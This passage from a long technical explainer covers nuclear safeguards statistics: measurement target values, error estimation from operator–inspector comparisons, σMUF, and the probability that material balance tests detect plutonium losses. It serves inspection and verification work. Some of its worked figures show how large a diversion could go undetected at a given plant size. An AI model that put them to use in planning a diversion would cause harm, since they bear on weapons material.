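| Whole batch | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.2275 |

Each percentage in the bottom row is the square root of the sum of the squares above it. For 5 kg of plutonium, the random error is 18 g and the systematic error 15 g, which combine to 24 g, or 0.48%. The calculation treats all four errors as independent. The volume and density errors are not quite independent, because staff use the density to calculate the volume, but both are so small that this makes little difference.

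Sampling accounts for 57% of the variance in measuring a single batch, and its random component is the largest single term in the uncertainty budget. The tank's volume and density measurements together account for less than a tenth of the variance, so a plant that already meets the target for new tanks would gain almost nothing from measuring volume more precisely.

Over a year, the systematic errors come to matter more than the random ones. If they last all year, they total 3.0 kg across the reference plant's 200 batches, compared with 0.26 kg for the random errors. Most of the systematic total comes in equal shares from sampling and laboratory analysis, each with a systematic error of 0.2%. The IAEA attributes the systematic sampling error to evaporation in the airlift, a device that uses air to raise liquid from the tank to the sampling point. If liquid evaporates on the way, the sample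 is more concentrated than the liquid in the tank. Drawing more samples with the same airlift will not remove this error.

The choice of equipment also changes the result:

| Tank and method of analysis | One batch, random (%) | One batch, systematic (%) | Standard deviation of 1,000 kg in 200 batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tank, isotope dilution, undiluted | 0.37 | 0.30 | 3.1 kg |
| Older tank, isotope dilution, undiluted | 0.47 | 0.35 | 3.5 kg |
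| New tank, isotope dilution after diluting | 0.43 | 0.38 | 3.8 kg |
| New tank, hybrid X-ray densitometer | 0.86 | 0.55 | 5.5 kg |

In the older tank, measuring the volume adds as much variance to one batch as sampling does. The hybrid densitometer passes X-rays through the solution and gives a quick result without the chemistry, but it has the largest uncertainty of the four. The systematic errors in the first two rows are close to the 0.3% assumed for the reference plant's receipts, so the plant's σMUF of 3.7 kg is realistic for one that meets the targets at its input.

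The combined column is unsuitable for calculations like these. An analyst who treated the 0.48% for one batch as random would get a standard deviation of 0.34 kg for the year, and treating it as systematic would give 4.8 kg. The correct value is 3.1 kg. The combined column suits a laboratory reporting one result with one uncertainty. The IAEA added it after a dispute in 2010 about how ITVs fit the general rules for stating uncertainty.

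The tables also do not show how long a systematic error lasts. In its notes on the X-ray densitometers, the IAEA describes the systematic part as short-term. If all four systematic errors in the batch took new values every month, their total over the year would be 0.9 kg instead of 3.0 kg.

### Who uses the values

Laboratories use the ITVs to judge their own performance, for example by analysing a reference material repeatedly and comparing the scatter and average error with the targets. Plant operators can use the ITVs to choose between methods or to support a claim that their measurements meet international standards.

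Inspectors need the ITVs to judge whether measurement error could explain a difference between their result and an operator's. Suppose an operator declares 2 kg of plutonium in a can on the basis of titration, and an inspector checks it with a neutron counter. If both measurements meet the targets, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 23 g, nearly all of it from the counter. A difference of 20 g is therefore unremarkable, but one of 100 g needs an explanation. Inspectors can also use the ITVs as guideline values for checking an operator's own estimate of σMUF.

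Designers can calculate an error budget before the plant is built, as in the input batch above, and see whether a better tank or sampler is worth the money. Instrument developers use the targets to find where improvement would help. For example, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory project *Evaluation of Safeguards Measurement Performances against the International Target Values* set out to identify the techniques for which better performance was available or necessary.

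Not all users give the target values the same status. Mayer, Aregbe and colleagues (2009) describe them as goals for laboratories, but also as a "reasonable (minimum) requirement" for safeguards authorities. A laboratory that narrowly misses a target value has failed only if the value is a minimum requirement. The IAEA states that the target values are not regulatory requirements, which leaves national authorities free to treat them more strictly.

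A plant can also have good reasons to accept worse measurements. *Applicability of International and DOE Target Values to ALD Destructive Measurement Applications* (2002) argued that the relevant target at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, depends on the material and the purpose of the measurement, and that uncertainties above the target were acceptable in some cases. This is sensible for the 100 waste drums, because halving their systematic error would remove only 50 g of uncertainty from a balance whose σMUF is several kilograms.

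### Prospective values

For new methods and unusual materials, the IAEA's database may hold too few pairs of measurements to make an estimate. The experts can then enter a prospective value based on technical judgement, laboratory experiments or a calculation from the known sources of error. This value stays in the table until inspectors and operators have collected enough data to replace it.

Some prospective values rest on limited evidence. For the Cristallini method, a newer way of sampling uranium hexafluoride, the IAEA gives 0.038% based on 16 pairs of samples and warns that the figure may change. For neutron collars that measure fresh fuel assemblies in about 20 minutes, the estimates come from a few field tests. For a portable system that measures uranium, the experts estimated the values for solutions by raising those for solid samples to allow for the extra measurement errors.

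Calculated prospective values may be too optimistic, because a calculation includes only the errors that someone has identified. 原 and colleagues report a simulation by Thomas Burr of Los Alamos National Laboratory in which uncertainties built up from known sources tended to be lower than those estimated from measurements. In several of the non-destructive assay tables, the IAEA marks prospective values only by printing them in blue instead of black, so a black-and-white copy loses the distinction.

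### When a plant's errors differ from the targets

An ITV describes what a typical laboratory should achieve, and a particular plant may do better or worse. If an analyst uses ITVs to calculate σMUF, for example because the plant has not shared its own data, the result may be too high or too low for that plant.

Suppose the systematic error in the reference plant's receipts is 0.6%, twice the assumed value. The true σMUF is then 6.4 kg, but the inspector still believes it is 3.7 kg. A threshold of 8.6 kg, which should give false alarms 1% of the time, will give them about 9% of the time. The test is also less likely than the inspector expects to detect a loss larger than the threshold. For a loss of 12 kg, the chance of detection is about 70% instead of 82%.

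A generous target value can hide a loss at a plant that measures well. If the real error is only 0.15%, the true σMUF is 2.6 kg, and a threshold of 6.1 kg would be enough for the same 1% false-alarm rate. With the threshold at 8.6 kg, the inspector would dismiss an apparent loss of 7 kg, which exceeds the threshold that the plant's real error justifies.

The values also apply only under stated conditions, which may not be met. The target for measuring uranium with the hybrid densitometer holds only above 150 g of uranium per litre, and dissolved mixed oxide fuel usually falls outside the conditions because it contains less uranium relative to its plutonium. Weighing outdoors with a scale that hangs from a crane can double the uncertainty. A plant that works outside the stated conditions may have larger errors even if its staff and instruments are as good as those at other plants.

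An asterisk in the sampling table means that the IAEA has not yet defined a value, not that the error is zero. Most materials have an asterisk in the column for systematic error, and leaving that error out of an uncertainty budget makes σMUF too small. The table for measuring uranium and plutonium by gamma rays has eighteen rows, including rows for hold-up in ventilation and process equipment, but only the row for research reactor fuel plates and rods contains numbers. A plant therefore has to work out its own value for gamma-ray measurements of hold-up, which can dominate the uncertainty of a whole balance.

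## How are the sizes of the measurement errors estimated?

The target values describe a typical laboratory, so an analyst who wants σMUF for a particular plant has to estimate that plant's own errors. Analysts can't observe errors directly because they don't know the true amount of plutonium in an item. They estimate the errors in two ways. The top-down method compares two parties' measurements of the same items and calculates the size of the errors from the scatter in the differences. The bottom-up method lists everything that could make an instrument's reading wrong and combines the effects.

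### Comparing the operator with the inspector

During an inspection, IAEA staff pick some of the operator's items at random and measure them again. The operator's value often comes from laboratory analysis, and the inspector's from a portable radiation detector. For each item the analyst calculates a relative difference, d, which is the operator's value minus the inspector's, divided by the operator's. The true amount cancels almost completely, leaving

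d = S + R

where S is the difference between the two parties' systematic errors and R the difference between their random errors.

An inspection lasts about a week, and a plant has one or a few a year. Bonner and colleagues therefore treat S as fixed during one inspection and newly drawn for the next. An analysis of variance can then separate the two kinds of error, because R makes the differences scatter within an inspection and S makes the averages of the inspections differ. For g inspections with n items each, the estimates are

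δR² = W / (g(n − 1))

δS² = V − δR²/n

W is the sum of the squared distances between each difference and its inspection's average, and V is the variance of the g averages. The second formula subtracts δR²/n because the averages would differ slightly even if S never changed.

*An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, lists 30 simulated differences from three inspections of ten items. They generated the data with δR and δS both equal to 1%, so readers can check how well the method recovers these values.

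| Inspection | Average difference (%) | Sum of squares around that average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.42 | 10.60 |
| 2 | −0.97 | 8.22 |
| 3 | −0.86 | 3.83 |

W is 22.65, so δR² = 22.65/27 = 0.84 and δR is 0.92%. The variance of the three averages is 0.60. Subtracting 0.08 leaves 0.52, so δS is 0.72%. The random error estimate is close to the true value, but the systematic error estimate is more than a quarter too low.

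The method detects only errors that change between inspections. An error that lasts for years shifts every average by the same amount, so it does not contribute to V, although it may appear as a persistent difference between the operator's and the inspector's measurements. If both calibrate with the same faulty reference material, the error cancels from d and even that difference does not appear.

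### Separating the two parties' errors

σMUF depends on the operator's errors alone, but d mixes them with the inspector's. The usual way to separate the random errors goes back to the statistician Frank Grubbs, who in 1948 published an estimator for items that two methods have each measured once. If one can holds more plutonium than the others, both readings go up. A random error changes only one of them. The covariance of the two sets of readings therefore estimates how much the true amounts vary from can to can, and whatever variance is left over in each set is random error:

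operator's random variance = variance of operator's readings − covariance

inspector's random variance = variance of inspector's readings − covariance

Here is an invented inspection of five cans:

| Can | Operator (g) | Inspector (g) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,020 | 5,025 |
| B | 4,960 | 5,005 |
| C | 5,040 | 5,065 |
| D | 4,980 | 4,965 |
| E | 5,000 | 5,015 |

The operator's readings have a variance of 1,000 g², the inspector's 1,300 g², and the covariance is 900 g². Subtracting the covariance from each variance gives a random error variance of 100 g² for the operator, a standard deviation of 10 g or 0.2%, and 400 g² for the inspector, a standard deviation of 20 g. The inspector's readings are also 15 g higher on average, but a shift that applies to every can changes neither the variances nor the covariance.

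To estimate the inspector's systematic variance, the analyst measures how much the inspector's average reading varies between inspections and subtracts the variation that random error and real differences between cans would explain. The operator's systematic variance is estimated the same way. In both cases, the analyst assumes that the cans hold the same amount on average at every inspection.

Five cans are far too few. Grubbs showed that his estimate of the inspector's random variance itself has a variance of

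[2σI⁴ + σO²σI² + σμ²(σO² + σI²)] / (n − 1)

where σO and σI are the random errors of operator and inspector and σμ is the standard deviation of the true amounts. With the values from the example, the standard error is 450 g² on an estimate of 400 g². Reducing it to a quarter of the estimate would take 82 cans, or 37 if every can held the same amount.

The estimator can even give a negative variance for the true amounts, which is impossible. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, show real measurements of uranium oxide drums from three inspections, with four drums in each. In two of the three, the inspector's readings tended to fall as the operator's rose, so the covariance, which serves as the estimate of that variance, was negative. For such cases, Burr and colleagues estimate only the two parties' combined errors,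 from the relative differences between their readings. That is enough to judge whether an operator and an inspector disagree too much, but it does not give the operator's share, which is needed to calculate σMUF.

### Why the systematic error is so uncertain

Each inspection provides only one value of S, however many cans the inspector measures. In the simulated data, 30 differences give a reasonable estimate of the random error, but the systematic error has to be estimated from only three averages. Leaving out the first inspection would make the estimate of δS² negative, because the other two averages happen to be close together.

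Even if inspectors measured enough cans to know each S exactly, the standard error of δS would be about 1/√(2(g − 1)) of its value, or 35% after five inspections. A 95% confidence interval would then run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Reducing the standard error to 10% would take 51 inspections, or about half a century at one a year, and few plants keep the same instruments that long.

The estimates are worse with realistic numbers of cans. In simulations of five inspections with ten items each, Bonner and colleagues found that the relative standard deviation was about 50% for the estimate of the operator's systematic error and between 8% and 37% for that of the random error, depending on the shape of the error distribution. Paired data therefore give the less precise estimate for the systematic errors, which account for 95% of the variance of MUF at the reference plant.

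### Adding up the known sources

Measurement laboratories usually work from the bottom up, following the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, known as the GUM. The analyst first writes the result as a formula, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …), whose inputs are everything that affects it, such as a count rate, a calibration constant or a correction for the thickness of a container. Each input has its own variance. The variance of the result is approximately

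σY² = Σ (∂f/∂Xᵢ)² σᵢ²

plus covariance terms if some inputs share an error. The derivative measures how strongly the result responds to each input. When the formula is a simple product, the relative variances add, which is how the budget for the input batch in the previous section worked.

This method needs no history of inspections, and it shows which sources of error are worth reducing. But its formulas can be inaccurate for radiation detectors, which staff typically calibrate with three to ten standards. Using simulations, Bonner and colleagues found that the usual approximations poorly predicted both the bias and the total error of the results. They recommend simulating the whole calibration instead.

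The GUM mainly deals with attaching one uncertainty to one result, and this led to a dispute over the target values in 2010. Most safeguards laboratories had adopted the GUM by then, and some of the experts reviewing the values asked why the tables should give random and systematic parts separately. Material balance evaluators replied that they could not add up measurements without the distinction. As a result, the tables kept the separate parts and added a combined column.

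The argument was partly about vocabulary, since early versions of the GUM discouraged the idea of a "true value", on which the safeguards error model depends. In October 2014, speakers at an IAEA symposium compared the two approaches in talks such as *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation* (2014) and *The Analysis of Measurement Errors as Outlined in GUM* (2014). *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards* (Alique, Aregbe and colleagues, 2022), written by 18 specialists from laboratories and inspectorates, gives the full comparison. According to the IAEA, all parties agreed that the approaches are complementary and suit different purposes, and the paper demonstrates that they are mathematically equivalent. The GUM briefly describes using analysis of variance on results from several laboratories, so the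 two sides were closer than the dispute suggested. A laboratory can follow the GUM and still report its random and systematic parts separately.

### Dark uncertainty

Unlike a bottom-up calculation, paired measurements also capture unidentified sources of error, as long as those vary between items or inspections. If the top-down estimate is clearly larger than the bottom-up one, the analyst has probably missed some source of error. Specialists call the missing part dark uncertainty.

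Uranium enrichment, for example, is commonly measured by counting the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at 185.7 keV. The count rate is proportional to the enrichment if the material is uniform and the container resembles those used in the calibration. Burr and colleagues report that bottom-up calculations for this method gave random errors from under 0.5% to about 1%, whereas operator–inspector comparisons for drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4%. If the calculation gives 1% and the comparisons give 3%, the error sources missing from the calculation have a standard deviation of √(3² − 1²) = 2.8%, and the sources it includes add little to the total error.

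Some of the gap may come from differences between drums. If one drum has a slightly thicker wall than the standards, every measurement of it will be wrong in the same direction. A technician who measured that drum fifty times would get consistent readings and conclude that the random error was small. Across many drums with different walls, these errors vary from drum to drum and look like random scatter.

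Dark uncertainty, the error from hidden sources, is hard to establish when the top-down estimate is uncertain. Burr and colleagues simulated a case with no hidden sources, in which the operator and inspector each had a total error of 8%. The differences between their measurements should have a standard deviation of 11%. The top-down estimate from three inspections of ten items was 12%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 21%. Hidden sources as large as all the known ones together would have raised the true standard deviation from 11% to 16%, which is also inside that interval.

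### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian methods let the analyst combine paired data with other knowledge, for example that a portable detector is probably less precise than a laboratory. Bonner and colleagues use approximate Bayesian computation, in which a computer draws possible error sizes from a prior distribution, which represents what the analyst believes beforehand. The computer simulates an inspection history for each draw and keeps the draws whose simulated data resemble the real data. They kept the closest 1% of 100,000 draws. The range of the kept values shows how uncertain the estimate is.

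The estimated variances cannot be negative because the prior excludes negative values. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, even when the errors did not follow a bell curve. The intervals were more sensitive to the prior. When the real error sizes varied 1.3 times as widely as the prior assumed, the intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. With three inspections of three items, the data hardly narrowed the prior, so the estimates mostly reflected the analyst's assumptions. *Bottom-up and Top-Down Uncertainty Quantification for Measurements*, a review from Los Alamos National Laboratory, also applies the technique to bottom-up estimates, so an analyst looking for dark uncertainty can compare two ranges instead of two single numbers.

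### What a wrong estimate does to the test

A wrong σMUF changes both the false alarm probability and the detection probability, as the example of a plant that misses its target values showed. In the table below, an inspector at the reference plant wants a 1% false alarm probability but has misjudged the systematic errors of both receipts and shipments by 50%, which is one standard deviation in Bonner and colleagues' simulations.

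| Estimated systematic errors | Estimated σMUF | Threshold | Real false alarm probability | Real chance of detecting a 12 kg loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the true size | 2.0 kg | 4.6 kg | 11% | 98% |
| Correct | 3.7 kg | 8.6 kg | 1% | 82% |
| One and a half times the true size | 5.5 kg | 12.7 kg | 0.03% | 42% |

The table is somewhat pessimistic, since the two estimates would not usually be wrong in the same direction by the same amount. But the inspector cannot tell which row applies.

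Inspectors face the same problem when they test the difference between an operator's and an inspector's measurement of one item. If they knew the standard deviation of d exactly, a threshold of 1.65 standard deviations would give a 5% false alarm probability in a one-sided test. Burr and colleagues calculated that when inspectors instead estimate it from three inspections of ten items each, with random and systematic errors of equal size, the real false alarm probability is 5% or less in only 38% of cases. It is higher for the 30 simulated differences above. Their estimated total standard deviation is 1.16%, but the true value is 1.41%, so the real false alarm probability is about 9%.

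A higher threshold protects against this. To be 99% sure of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the inspector needs a threshold of 2.94 estimated standard deviations, or 4.23 if the systematic error is four times the random one. But a higher threshold also makes falsification harder to detect. If the estimate is right and somebody has falsified an item by 3.3 standard deviations, the chance of detecting this falls from 95% with the usual threshold to 64% with 2.94 and 18% with 4.23. An inspector could avoid assuming a shape for the error distribution by using the largest and smallest past differences as limits, but at 99% confidence this would require data from 130 inspections.

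Poor estimates also distort the planning of inspections. Burr and colleagues simulated a stock of 200 items in which the inspector's random error was 5% and the systematic error 0.5%. Inspectors needed to measure 22 items for a 95% chance of detecting a total discrepancy of 8 kg. Planners who had estimated the errors from two earlier inspections of two items each were typically off by about 13 items. Larger studies reduced this to between 6 and 8 items, but even five inspections of 100 items only reduced it to 6, probably because five inspections still provided only five values of the systematic error.

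For a series of balances, the consequences depend on the test. Bonner and colleagues simulated twelve monthly balances with a loss of one σMUF in each of four consecutive months, and let δR vary by 30% and δS by 50%. For a test on the running total of MUF, the detection probability was nominally 50%, but its 95% interval ran from 11% to 92%. For a version of Page's test, which restarts its running sum whenever the sum falls below zero, the interval was 96% to 100%. Page's test may be less robust than this comparison suggests, because it detected the simulated loss almost every time, which left little room for a wrong σ to change the result. A smaller loss would have tested its robustness more severely.

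## How small a loss can a single material balance detect?

A single balance can reliably detect a loss only if the loss is several times σMUF. The multiple depends on how many false alarms and missed losses the inspector will accept. With a 5% false alarm probability and a 95% detection probability, the multiple is 3.29. Detecting the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, at these probabilities therefore requires a σMUF no larger than 2.43 kg.

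### The one-sided test

Assume that the analyst knows σMUF, written σ below, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve. If nothing is missing, MUF scatters around zero. The inspector sets an alarm threshold of kσ and chooses k so that a balance with no loss exceeds it with probability α:

1 − Φ(k) = α

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below z. For α = 5%, k is 1.645.

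If M kilograms are missing, the bell curve keeps its width, but its centre moves from zero to M. The threshold then lies k − M/σ standard deviations above the new centre, so the chance that MUF exceeds it is

detection probability = 1 − Φ(k − M/σ) = Φ(M/σ − k)

To reach a detection probability p, the loss has to be

M = (k + z)σ, where Φ(z) = p

For p = 95%, z is also 1.645, so M = 3.29σ. The first 1.645σ keeps false alarms rare, and the second keeps missed losses rare.

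Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh (1972) derived the formula for an IAEA working group when the present safeguards system was new. Their paper, *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)*, includes a chart from which inspectors could read the answer. It expresses both M and σ as percentages of the material fed into the plant. In its example, an inspector who wants to detect a loss of 2% of the feed needs a σ of 0.6%. For the reference plant, 2% of the feed is 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities.

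Avenhaus and colleagues tested only for losses, partly because the formula is simpler and partly because a safeguards authority mainly cares about a MUF that is too large. A two-sided test also gives an alarm for an apparent gain. For the same 5% false alarm probability, its threshold is 1.96σ, so it misses more losses than a one-sided test. The argument for using it is that an unexplained gain can also be a warning. An operator who understates the stock this year creates a surplus that somebody could remove later without the accounts showing a loss.

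### The detection curve

The table shows the detection probability for three thresholds. The 3σ threshold is one of the conventional choices in the IAEA's 2022 glossary. In a one-sided test, it gives a false alarm about once in 740 balances.

| M/σ | Loss at the reference plant (kg) | Detection, 5% false alarms (1.645σ) | Detection, 1% false alarms (2.326σ) | Detection, 3σ threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
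| 0 | 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 13% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 64% | 37% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 9.2 | 80% | 57% | 31% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 91% | 75% | 50% |
| 3.29 | 12.2 | 95% | 83% | 61% |
| 4 | 14.8 | 99% | 95% | 84% |
| 5 | 18.5 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

Nothing is missing in the first row, so its percentages are false alarm rates. The percentages just below it show that the test is hardly more likely to give an alarm for a small loss than for no loss.

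The smallest loss that a single material balance can reliably detect is larger than the alarm threshold. A loss equal to the threshold triggers an alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the observed MUF below the true loss as above it.

With a 1% false alarm probability, the loss that can be detected with 95% probability rises from 3.29σ to 3.97σ, so σ must be 2.0 kg or less to detect a loss of 8 kg. Many IAEA publications use different probabilities, so a "detectable loss" means little unless both the false alarm and detection probabilities are stated. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA says the false alarm probability is usually 5% or less and counts 90% as a "high" detection probability when planning how many items to sample. At 5% and 90%, the detectable loss in a balance test would be 2.93σ.

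### What the reference plant can detect

The table applies the test to the reference plant and to the larger version with eight times the throughput.

| | 1,000 kg a year | 8,000 kg a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| σMUF | 3.7 kg | 28.9 kg |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | 6.1 kg | 47.5 kg |
| Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | 70% | 9% |
| Smallest loss detected 95% of the time | 12.2 kg | 95 kg |
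| Largest loss with no more than a 20% chance of detection | 3.0 kg | 23 kg |

At the larger plant, a loss of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 9%. A diverter who accepted a one in five risk of an alarm could take 23 kg in a year, nearly three significant quantities. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. A later section covers this dispute.

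The smaller plant is close enough to the target to reach it with better measurements. If staff halved the systematic error in the receipts, σMUF would fall to 2.6 kg and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would rise to 92%. Recalibrating the receipt and shipment instruments four times a year would bring that chance to 99% if each calibration replaced the whole systematic error. If half of the systematic variance persisted after each calibration, the chance would never quite reach 95%.

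Reducing throughput to about 640 kg a year would also lower σMUF to 2.43 kg, if the instruments, batch size and inventory stayed the same.

The invented plants in the IAEA's statistics manual give similar results. At the mixed oxide plant, where σMUF is 3.3 kg of plutonium, a material balance would detect an 8 kg loss about 79% of the time. The low enriched uranium plant does much better, although it handles 240 tonnes a year. Its σMUF for uranium-235 is 6 or 11 kg, depending on the bookkeeping, so the smallest loss a balance can detect 95% of the time is 20 or 36 kg. Both are well below the significant quantity of 75 kg, so a single annual balance is enough to detect the loss of that quantity.

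All of this assumes that 8 kg is the right amount to look for. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of the weapon-grade plutonium needed for a pure fission bomb. They range from 1 kg, for a one-kiloton weapon by a highly capable designer, to 6 kg, for a 20-kiloton weapon by a designer with low technical capability. A highly capable designer would need an estimated 3 kg for a 20-kiloton weapon. A material balance at the smaller reference plant would detect a loss of 6 kg about half the time and a loss of 3 kg one time in five. Detecting 3 kg with 95% probability would require a σMUF of 0.91 kg, which is less than 0.1% of the plant's throughput.

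### When the balance does not centre on zero

The formula assumes that MUF would average zero if nobody took anything. Avenhaus and colleagues drew on an analysis of more than 200 historical MUF values and found that the average was always slightly positive. They attributed this to unmeasured process losses, because measurement bias would be as likely to produce an apparent gain.

Their remedy was to test in two steps. The inspector first checks whether measurement error alone could explain the MUF, as it could for 80% of the values in one of their data sets. If not, the inspector raises the threshold by the average of past MUFs and investigates only if the new MUF exceeds the higher threshold too.

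Suppose that 1 kg of new hold-up goes unmeasured at the reference plant every year. With the ordinary threshold of 6.1 kg, the false alarm probability would be 8.5% instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to 7.1 kg would restore it to 5%, but the inspector has to know that the extra kilogram is hold-up. If an employee had been stealing 1 kg a year, the historical average would include the thefts, and raising the threshold to match would treat them as hold-up.

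### The IAEA's plant-level values

Before anyone has calculated σMUF for a plant, an inspector can use a standard value for that type of plant. The IAEA calls these values international standards of accountancy and writes them δE. Each is the standard deviation expected when a plant closes a balance, as a fraction of throughput. δE covers the whole balance, unlike the international target values, which apply to single measurements.

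The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists seven values and explains that the analyst multiplies them by the throughput. Multiplying the result by 3.29 gives what older safeguards literature calls the expected accountancy capability, E:

E = 3.29 × δE × throughput

| Type of plant | δE | E as a share of throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Uranium fabrication | 0.3% | 1.0% |
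| Plutonium fabrication | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 13% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% | 82% |

For a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the expected σMUF is 80 kg and E is 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. For a plutonium fuel plant of the same size, they are 40 kg and 132 kg. At the reprocessing plant, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would be about 6%, one percentage point more than the false alarm probability. E is 8 kg or less only if the plant reprocesses no more than about 243 kg a year.

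The 2022 edition keeps all seven values unchanged, although the IAEA now states that they date from the 1970s. They are high compared with the reference plant, whose σMUF is a little under 0.4% of throughput and whose input errors are close to the current target values. A modern plant that does no better than δE therefore probably has a measurement problem.

The IAEA still compares σMUF with δE when it evaluates a balance. The 2001 edition gives the purpose as determining whether the operator's measurement system is "adequate for safeguards purposes". The larger reference plant would pass easily, since its σMUF is 28.9 kg and the standard for reprocessing is 80 kg, but it would still miss an 8 kg loss more than nine times in ten. The comparison tests whether a plant measures as well as others of its kind, which is much easier for a large plant than detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

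### Limits in US rules

In Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission directly limits the uncertainty for the plants it licenses. It calls MUF the inventory difference and σMUF the standard error of the inventory difference.

The limits are mostly percentages of the active inventory, which is the sum of the opening inventory, closing inventory, additions and removals, excluding any amount that appears more than once and comes from the same measurement. In the long-standing version of the rules, plants with the most sensitive material take stock every six months. They must investigate and report any standard error of at least 0.1% of the active inventory, and any inventory difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed amount (200 g for plutonium).

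Over six months, the reference plant would receive 500 kg, ship 500 kg and count 50 kg at each stocktaking, for an active inventory of 1,100 kg. The limit on the standard error would be 1.1 kg, but the plant's would be about 2.0 kg, so it would have to report every balance. If the plant improved its measurements until it just met the limit, the alarm threshold would be 3.3 kg and the smallest loss it could detect 95% of the time would be 5.1 kg.

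At 8,000 kg a year, however, the active inventory for six months would be 8,100 kg. A plant with a standard error just under the 8.1 kg limit would have a threshold of about 24 kg, and a loss would have to reach about 38 kg to be detected 95% of the time. A percentage limit forces a plant to measure well, but the loss that can escape detection still grows with the plant's active inventory.

Other parts of the rules use fixed amounts. For low enriched uranium fuel plants, twice the standard error must stay below 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25% of the active inventory, whichever is larger. For the most sensitive material, operators must also monitor each stage of the process with a test that has at least a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of five "formula kilograms". Each kilogram of plutonium counts as 2.5 formula kilograms, so five formula kilograms is 2 kg of plutonium. With a 5% false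 alarm probability, the test's standard deviation could be no more than 0.61 kg. This is achievable because the test covers one stage over a few days instead of a whole plant over half a year.

In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to revise its regulations, so anyone applying these figures should check them against the current text.

### What a non-significant result means

If MUF stays below the threshold, the inspector can be fairly confident that no very large loss occurred. At the smaller reference plant, a loss of 12.2 kg or more would have triggered an alarm at least 95% of the time. At the larger plant, the loss would have to be at least 95 kg for the same probability of detection. A MUF below the threshold is weaker evidence against a loss of 8 kg.

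Suppose that, before seeing the balance, an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody took exactly 8 kg during the year and a 99% chance that nobody took anything. The smaller plant's test would miss the loss 30% of the time and would stay silent 95% of the time if there was none. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a loss after a balance with no alarm is

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.3%

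At the smaller plant, a balance with no alarm reduces the probability that 8 kg is missing to about a third of its prior value. At the larger plant, where the chance of failing to detect such a loss is 91%, the probability falls only from 1% to 0.96%, so the inspector would learn almost nothing from a year of measurements about whether the material was missing. The 1% prior is arbitrary, but any small prior would fall by about the same factors.

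These figures use only the fact that there was no alarm, but the observed MUF gives more information. Under the same assumptions, a MUF of zero at the smaller plant would reduce the probability of a loss from 1% to about 0.1%. A MUF of +5 kg would also pass the test, because the threshold is 6.1 kg, but it would raise the probability to 1.8%. Any MUF above 4 kg raises the probability because it is closer to the 8 kg expected from a loss of that size than to zero. An inspector who records only "not significant" loses the difference between these two results.

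A confidence interval avoids this problem. The IAEA's example is MUF ± 2σ, which should contain the true MUF about 95% of the time. For an observed +5 kg at the smaller plant, the interval runs from −2.4 kg to +12.4 kg. It includes both zero and 8 kg, so the balance does not distinguish between them. Readers can calculate the interval from the limits of accuracy that inspectors must state with each MUF.

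The IAEA's wording has moved slightly in this direction. In its 2001 glossary's example of a hypothesis test, the null hypothesis "would be accepted" if the result fell inside the expected interval. In the 2022 version, there would only be "no evidence to reject" it.

With the 1% prior, most alarms at either plant would be false. A significant MUF would raise the probability of an 8 kg loss to only about 12% at the smaller plant and to less than 2% at the larger one.

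Every probability here also assumes that the operator reported its measurements honestly. If a state removes 8 kg and overstates the closing inventory by the same amount, MUF is unchanged, and the test is no more likely to give an alarm than if nothing had been removed.

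## How do inspectors test a balance whose figures may be falsified?

Because the operator supplies every figure in MUF, inspectors remeasure some of the items and use the differences to correct MUF. The corrected figure, MUF−D, estimates the true loss even if false records hide part or all of it. But it also contains the inspectors' measurement errors, which are often larger than the operator's.

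### The D statistic

Inspectors sort the material into strata, which are groups of similar items such as cans of powder or drums of scrap. In a stratum of N items they pick n at random, measure them, and scale up the average difference:

stratum difference = N × average of (operator's value − inspector's value)

D combines the strata with the same signs as in the MUF equation:

D = (differences for opening inventory and receipts) − (differences for shipments and closing inventory)

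Suppose the reference plant's closing inventory is ten cans, and the operator declares 5.0 kg of plutonium in each. Inspectors measure four of them and find 4.2 kg on average. The stratum difference is 10 × 0.8 = 8 kg. The closing inventory is subtracted in the material balance, so D is −8 kg if the other strata show no difference.

The same statistic can compare a shipper's figures with a receiver's. In an example from the IAEA's manual, both parties measured 22 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, and the shipper's total for uranium-235 was 1.58 kg lower than the receiver's. The standard deviation of D was 1.73 kg, so measurement error easily explains the gap.

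### Recovering the loss

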